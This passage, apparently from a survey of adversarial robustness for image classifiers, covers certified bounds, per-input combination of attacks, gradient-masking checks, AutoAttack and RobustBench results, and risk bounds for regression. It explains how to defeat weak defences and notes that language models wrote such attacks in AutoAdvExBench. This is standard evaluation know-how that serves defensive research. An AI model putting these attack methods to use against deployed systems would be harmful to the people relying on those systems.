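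The certificate covers every policy over S(x), even though the calculation never searches for the attacker's best point. Whatever policy the attacker uses, π(x, y) lies in the box, so every number the network computes from it lies in the corresponding range. The same is true of each draw from a randomised policy. The calculation takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes.

The bound may be loose, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists. With ε = 0.2, the method gives a lower bound of −0.2 and cannot certify the input, although the lowest score in the box is 0.1. The method adds the minima of h₁ and h₂, but h₁ is smallest when x₂ is low and h₂ is smallest when x₂ is high, so no single input attains both. Here it can certify only radii below 0.125, although the network is correct for every radius below 0.25.

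The slack usually grows from layer to layer, and a deep network trained without regard to certificates may get no useful one. Uesato and colleagues describe training methods that optimise the certificate itself, so that the bound stays close to the true worst case. There are also exact methods, including one based on mixed-integer linear programming that, according to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, researchers had scaled to networks of reasonable size by 2020. The same paper notes that adversarial training still did well against provable defences in benchmarks, though without their guarantees.

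### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a classifier gets ten inputs right before any attack. Policy A fools it on inputs 1 to 3, policy B on inputs 3 to 5, and policy C on inputs 5 and 6. Used separately, the policies leave accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80% on these ten inputs. An attacker who has all three can use A on inputs 1 to 3, B on 4 and 5, and C on 6, which lowers accuracy to 40%.

This choice is also an attack policy. For each labelled input, it applies A, B and C in turn and returns the first output that the classifier misclassifies, or x if all three fail. Every output lies in S(x), and the policy is deterministic if A, B and C are. The true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 40%.

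The error totals for separate attacks do not determine the classifier's accuracy against all of them combined. On ten inputs, three policies that cause 3, 3 and 2 errors could together cause anywhere from 3 to 8, so the combined accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Calculating it requires a record of which inputs the classifier got wrong under each attack. For each training method compared in the previous section, the lowest accuracy under any one of the five attacks is therefore only an upper bound, and combining the attacks image by image could give a lower figure.

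*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports four attacks on a face classifier trained with a privacy technique called MID. On 1,024 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, the attacks left accuracies of 0.9%, 0.9%, 16.9% and 88.8%. Someone who had run only the weakest attack would have reported a very robust network. Yet the network classified no image correctly under all four attacks, since the roughly nine images it still got right under each of the two strongest were misclassified under some other attack.

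### Checking the attack

The assessor should start by attacking the complete system, including whatever the defence adds to the classifier, with an attack adapted to that system. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) shows how much the result can depend on this step. Language models wrote attacks on adversarial-example defences, including several from a self-study collection. One of these was 93.0% accurate without an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o reduced its accuracy only to 91.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in its "thinking" mode, reduced it to 0%. On another, Sonnet 3.7 without that mode failed to lower accuracy at all, while the older Sonnet 3.5 reduced it from 92.3% to 0.2%. Each defence was the same under every attack, so the high accuracies showed only that the attacks had failed.

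Besides restarts, a thorough test uses more than one loss. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 2 and a developer multiplies all the scores by 100. No prediction changes, but the runner-up's probability falls to about e^−200, or 10^−87, which is too small for standard 32-bit floating point to represent. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero and PGD cannot move. The difference between the two scores still has a useful gradient. Uesato and colleagues used this difference as the loss for their attack because scores respond to the input more linearly than probabilities do.

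The next check is an attack that needs no gradients. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which picks a random direction, measures the loss a short distance away on either side, and estimates the slope from the difference. Consider a classifier that rounds its single input down to a multiple of 0.1, with a loss equal to the rounded value. At 0.42 the gradient is zero. Measuring at 0.52 and 0.32 gives losses of 0.5 and 0.3, so the estimated slope is 1 and the attack increases the input to raise the loss. Measuring at 0.43 and 0.41 would give a slope of zero, so the estimate depends on the distance chosen. Each direction takes two forward passes, and a good estimate in thousands of dimensions needs many directions.

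*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a gradient-free attack as the standard addition to an ensemble of attacks when gradients may mislead. The paper studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can mispredict the effect of replacing a pixel's value completely. Random search avoids that error by keeping a change only when it improves the loss for the attacker, but it wastes many attempts, so neither method makes the other unnecessary. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, random search did worse than a gradient attack on three of five networks, by 9.8 points on one.

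The assessor should then enlarge the radius. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so accuracy under the best attack cannot rise as ε grows. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, S(x) contains every valid image, so the true robust accuracy of any classifier that predicts more than one class is zero. If the measured accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is failing. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports this check on its own CIFAR-10 defence, where accuracy fell almost to zero as the radius rose from 4/255 to 32/255.

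Finally, some results point to masked gradients, which give an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples exist. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box search has failed. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* found this pattern in two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF, but not in its own. Another sign of masked gradients is a one-step attack that beats a multi-step attack over the same S(x). Passing these tests does not prove a defence sound, because all the attacks tried may share a weakness.

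### The re-evaluations of 2018

Uesato and colleagues applied stronger attacks to five defences. They also re-ran the developers' original attacks on each defence under common conditions.

| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
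| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

The denoising network won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. Its developers then tested it with images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy to zero.

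PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to make each input more probable before classifying it. Gradients vanish when propagated back through this long optimisation, so Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with SPSA. SPSA also defeated JPEG compression, which has no useful gradient either. Against random resizing, they averaged the attacker's objective over random draws, the natural approach to a randomised classifier. Even an attack of this type overstated the robustness of the randomised ensembles discussed earlier, so 1% is again only an upper bound.

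The same paper examined a detector that flags improbable images. The detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When the attacker also optimised for a high probability under the detector's model, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

Adversarial training was the exception: accuracy was 51% under SPSA alone and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, but it fits the earlier finding that many restarts of PGD reach similar losses.

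### AutoAttack and the leading results

Each of those attacks took an expert's time, and researchers who design their own tests can stop too early. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published a fixed procedure, AutoAttack, in 2020. It combines four methods, image by image:

- APGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes, maximising cross-entropy;
- APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides a difference of scores by the spread among the highest scores, so that rescaling them has no effect;
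- FAB, which looks for the nearest point across a decision boundary;
- Square, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack often finds errors that PGD misses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step method was 51.31% accurate under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack. The gap tends to be smaller for networks trained against multi-step attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet networks trained with three-step PGD, whose accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

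RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its table from late 2020, the top network scored 65.87%, while four published CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% scored 1.35% or less. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, not far below the 45.8% they had reported in 2017.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading entries as of July 2026:

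| Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these records had stood for some time. The best ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 had risen by 9.4 points since late 2020, but AutoAttack still caused errors on about 20% of the images that the leading network otherwise classified correctly. Its clean accuracy was 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness should always report this loss, because readers can't tell from the robust network's clean accuracy alone how much the training reduced it.

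All four leading networks use a technique that *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced. After training, it replaces internal values that lie close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, which may block an attack but also removes the gradient there. The paper therefore tested a ResNet-18 with an adapted PGD that avoids changing the values the technique would suppress. Accuracy was lower than under ordinary PGD but still clearly higher than the unmodified network's. The test is encouraging, but the defence's own developers designed it and ran it on a much smaller network than the leading four. Results from an independent attack fitted to those four networks would be better evidence.

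*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) invites such attacks, partly to keep new defences from adapting to AutoAttack. Developers who work against a fixed test may end up with networks that resist its four methods and little else. The leaderboard also accepts only certain kinds of model, because a standard attack is not reliable for every design.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects instead that AutoAttack reduces almost every network without robust training to below 10% accuracy, so it cannot rank them. It adds that critics have found AutoAttack's altered images easy to detect and its results sensitive to image resolution. The first point is a fair reason to use a milder test when comparing networks without robust training. Easy detection matters only if the system has a detector, in which case the attack should try to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

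### Attacks outside the norm ball

All these figures concern small changes to pixel values. A real attacker might put a sticker on a road sign, rotate a photograph or submit a picture unlike any in the data. A classifier can be provably correct on every ball of radius 8/255 and still fail against each of these attacks.

A classifier that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another, because a guarantee for one perturbation set extends to a second only if the second lies inside the first. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, about 0.031, but the usual ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.5, about 16 times as large. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks tested under several norms. Such a gap depends heavily on the radius chosen for each norm.

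Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers on images further from the training set. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures designed around it, while a person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

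The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment could have shown that one classifier was consistently right, but none was. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to divide robust networks, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

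This shows that robustness within S(x) does not make a classifier categorize images as people do. It does not contradict any published robust accuracy, since the pictures are not small perturbations of test images.

A defender of the method can reply that the policy formulation does not require a norm ball. S(x) can be any set that one can specify, such as all rotations of an image by up to 30 degrees or all placements of a sticker on it. The best policy still solves the inner maximisation at each input under the same mild conditions. The training loop also stays the same, but it needs an attack that can search the new set.

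One such set is the union of several balls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* considers an attacker who may use an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbation on each image (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes). The simple policy runs PGD for each norm and keeps the result with the highest loss. At every iteration, the paper's own attack tries one step for each norm, projects each result into that norm's ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. Training against this attack gave 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all three norms together, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

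When a change has no simple formula, a network can learn the set S(x) of allowed images from examples. Suppose a network G(x, δ) redraws the image x under conditions described by δ, such as the weather. Then S(x) is the set of images G(x, δ) for all permitted δ, and an attack policy chooses δ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes work on learned models of natural variation and on certificates for real-world shifts.

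The reply answers the objection that the theory is tied to norms. In practice, though, someone still has to think of an attack before including it in S(x), and a certificate over a learned set covers only the images that G can produce. An attack outside the set does not refute the claim of robustness, but the claim offers no protection against it.

### Estimating risk for a set not used in training

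The real attacker's set may differ from the one used in training, so it would help to estimate the risk for several sets without collecting new data each time. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, do this for support vector regression, which predicts a band in which a number should lie. The attacker may move a data point anywhere within a region A around it. The adversarial risk is the probability that some point of this region falls outside the band.

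Training uses a finite set  of perturbed points in place of A, such as the centre of a disk and four points on its edge. If all of  lies in A, Campi and colleagues count the training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

- part of the example's region A lies outside the band;
- one of its points in  lies exactly on the band's edge.

The first condition counts errors on the training data, and the second measures how closely the band was fitted to that data. From this count k, the number of examples N and a chosen confidence level, the theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the adversarial risk. Both approach k/N as N grows. The result needs no test set and assumes very little about the data distribution. If Â extends beyond A, the count must also include examples with a point of Â outside the band, and the theorem gives only an upper bound.

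In their example, N is 500, the regions are disks of varying size, and the bounds hold with 99.99% confidence:

| Points used in training | Half-width of band | k | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points alone | 0.38 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Centre and four edge points | 0.43 | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Same, with edge points 1.5 times as far out | 0.46 | 4 | at most 4.4% |

The first predictor was trained without an attacker, yet the method still bounds its risk against one. The other two predictors have smaller upper bounds but wider bands, so their predictions are less precise.

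Computing the count k requires checking whether each region lies entirely inside the band. For a linear predictor and a norm ball, this is a convex problem that standard software can solve. For more flexible predictors, Campi and colleagues suggest checking a grid of points, which could miss a violation and make k too small, just as a weak attack misses errors. Their theorems extend to other methods based on the same kind of optimisation, but not to deep networks. For those, changing S(x) means rerunning the attacks and recomputing the certificates.
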